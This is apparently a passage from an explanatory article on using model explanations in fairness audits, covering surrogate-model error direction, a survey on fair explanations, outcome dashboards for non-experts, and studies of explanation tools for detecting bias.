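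They also prove that the simple model's demographic parity gap, minus the original model's gap, equals the difference between the two groups' average signed errors. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of 100 applicants in group 1 and 40 of 100 in group 0. The simple model wrongly shows five of the group 1 approvals as refusals and five of the group 0 refusals as approvals. Its approval rates are 55% and 45%, so it shows a gap of 10 points when the real gap is 20, even though its fidelity is 95% for both groups. An auditor who uses a simple model to check for disparities therefore needs to check the direction of its errors as well as their number.

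*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey from May 2026, extends the idea beyond fidelity and describes three ways explanations can serve groups unequally. The model may have learned from too few members of a group, the simple approximation may fit that group's cases badly, or the group may be less able to act on the advice. For example, telling a refused applicant to earn another $15,000 is of little use if they have no prospect of a better-paid job.

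The survey proposes that an explanation method is fair if people who are alike in every relevant feature get the same distribution of explanations, whatever their group. A lender that gave different reasons to applicants who differed only by group would fail this test. But a method that gave everyone the same meaningless chart would pass, so explanations also need to be checked for accuracy. The test also requires deciding which features are relevant, which is partly a moral question. According to the survey, no existing metric measures whether different groups can understand their explanations equally well.

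### What does an explanation add for an auditor?

Sometimes an auditor needs only the approval rates for each group. A table of predicted pass rates would have immediately shown that the bar exam model was unfair, since the rate was 0% for black men and 100% for everyone else. Deck and colleagues report that some researchers think auditors don't need explanations at all, and that explanations can mislead a regulator mainly concerned with how outcomes differ between groups.

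People without technical training can often use outcome figures too. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard of fairness metrics for a program that suggests job vacancies. Most of the metrics were based on outcomes. Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, although the median score on a test of understanding the dashboard was only 43%. The dashboard's home page listed the three groups with the worst results, which probably made the task easier.

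Unlike outcome rates, explanations can help show which part of a model to investigate, though the standard tools in 2021 were not designed for this. Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021), in *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, checked four of them. All four identified influential features, but only one compared accuracy between groups, and none flagged sensitive attributes or problems in how the data had been prepared.

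More recent evidence suggests that explanations are better for choosing cases to examine than for choosing between models. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, studied models that detect hate speech. They scored how heavily each prediction relied on words for a race, gender or religion, then measured how much the prediction changed when they swapped those words for another group's. With the best explanation methods, predictions with higher scores tended to change more. But the scores did not reliably identify the fairest of several models. An auditor who can run the model can swap the words directly, so the scores are mainly useful for deciding which comments to test first.

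People who control a model can also manipulate its explanations to hide unfairness, so an explanation can't prove that a model is fair. An auditor can still use one to decide what to test. The lender's approval rates show only that group 0 gets fewer loans, while the feature shares point to years in work as a source of the gap. The auditor could then ask the lender to count years of care as well as years in work and refit the formula. The lender could report how many loans the new formula would give each group and how many past borrowers it would have misjudged.
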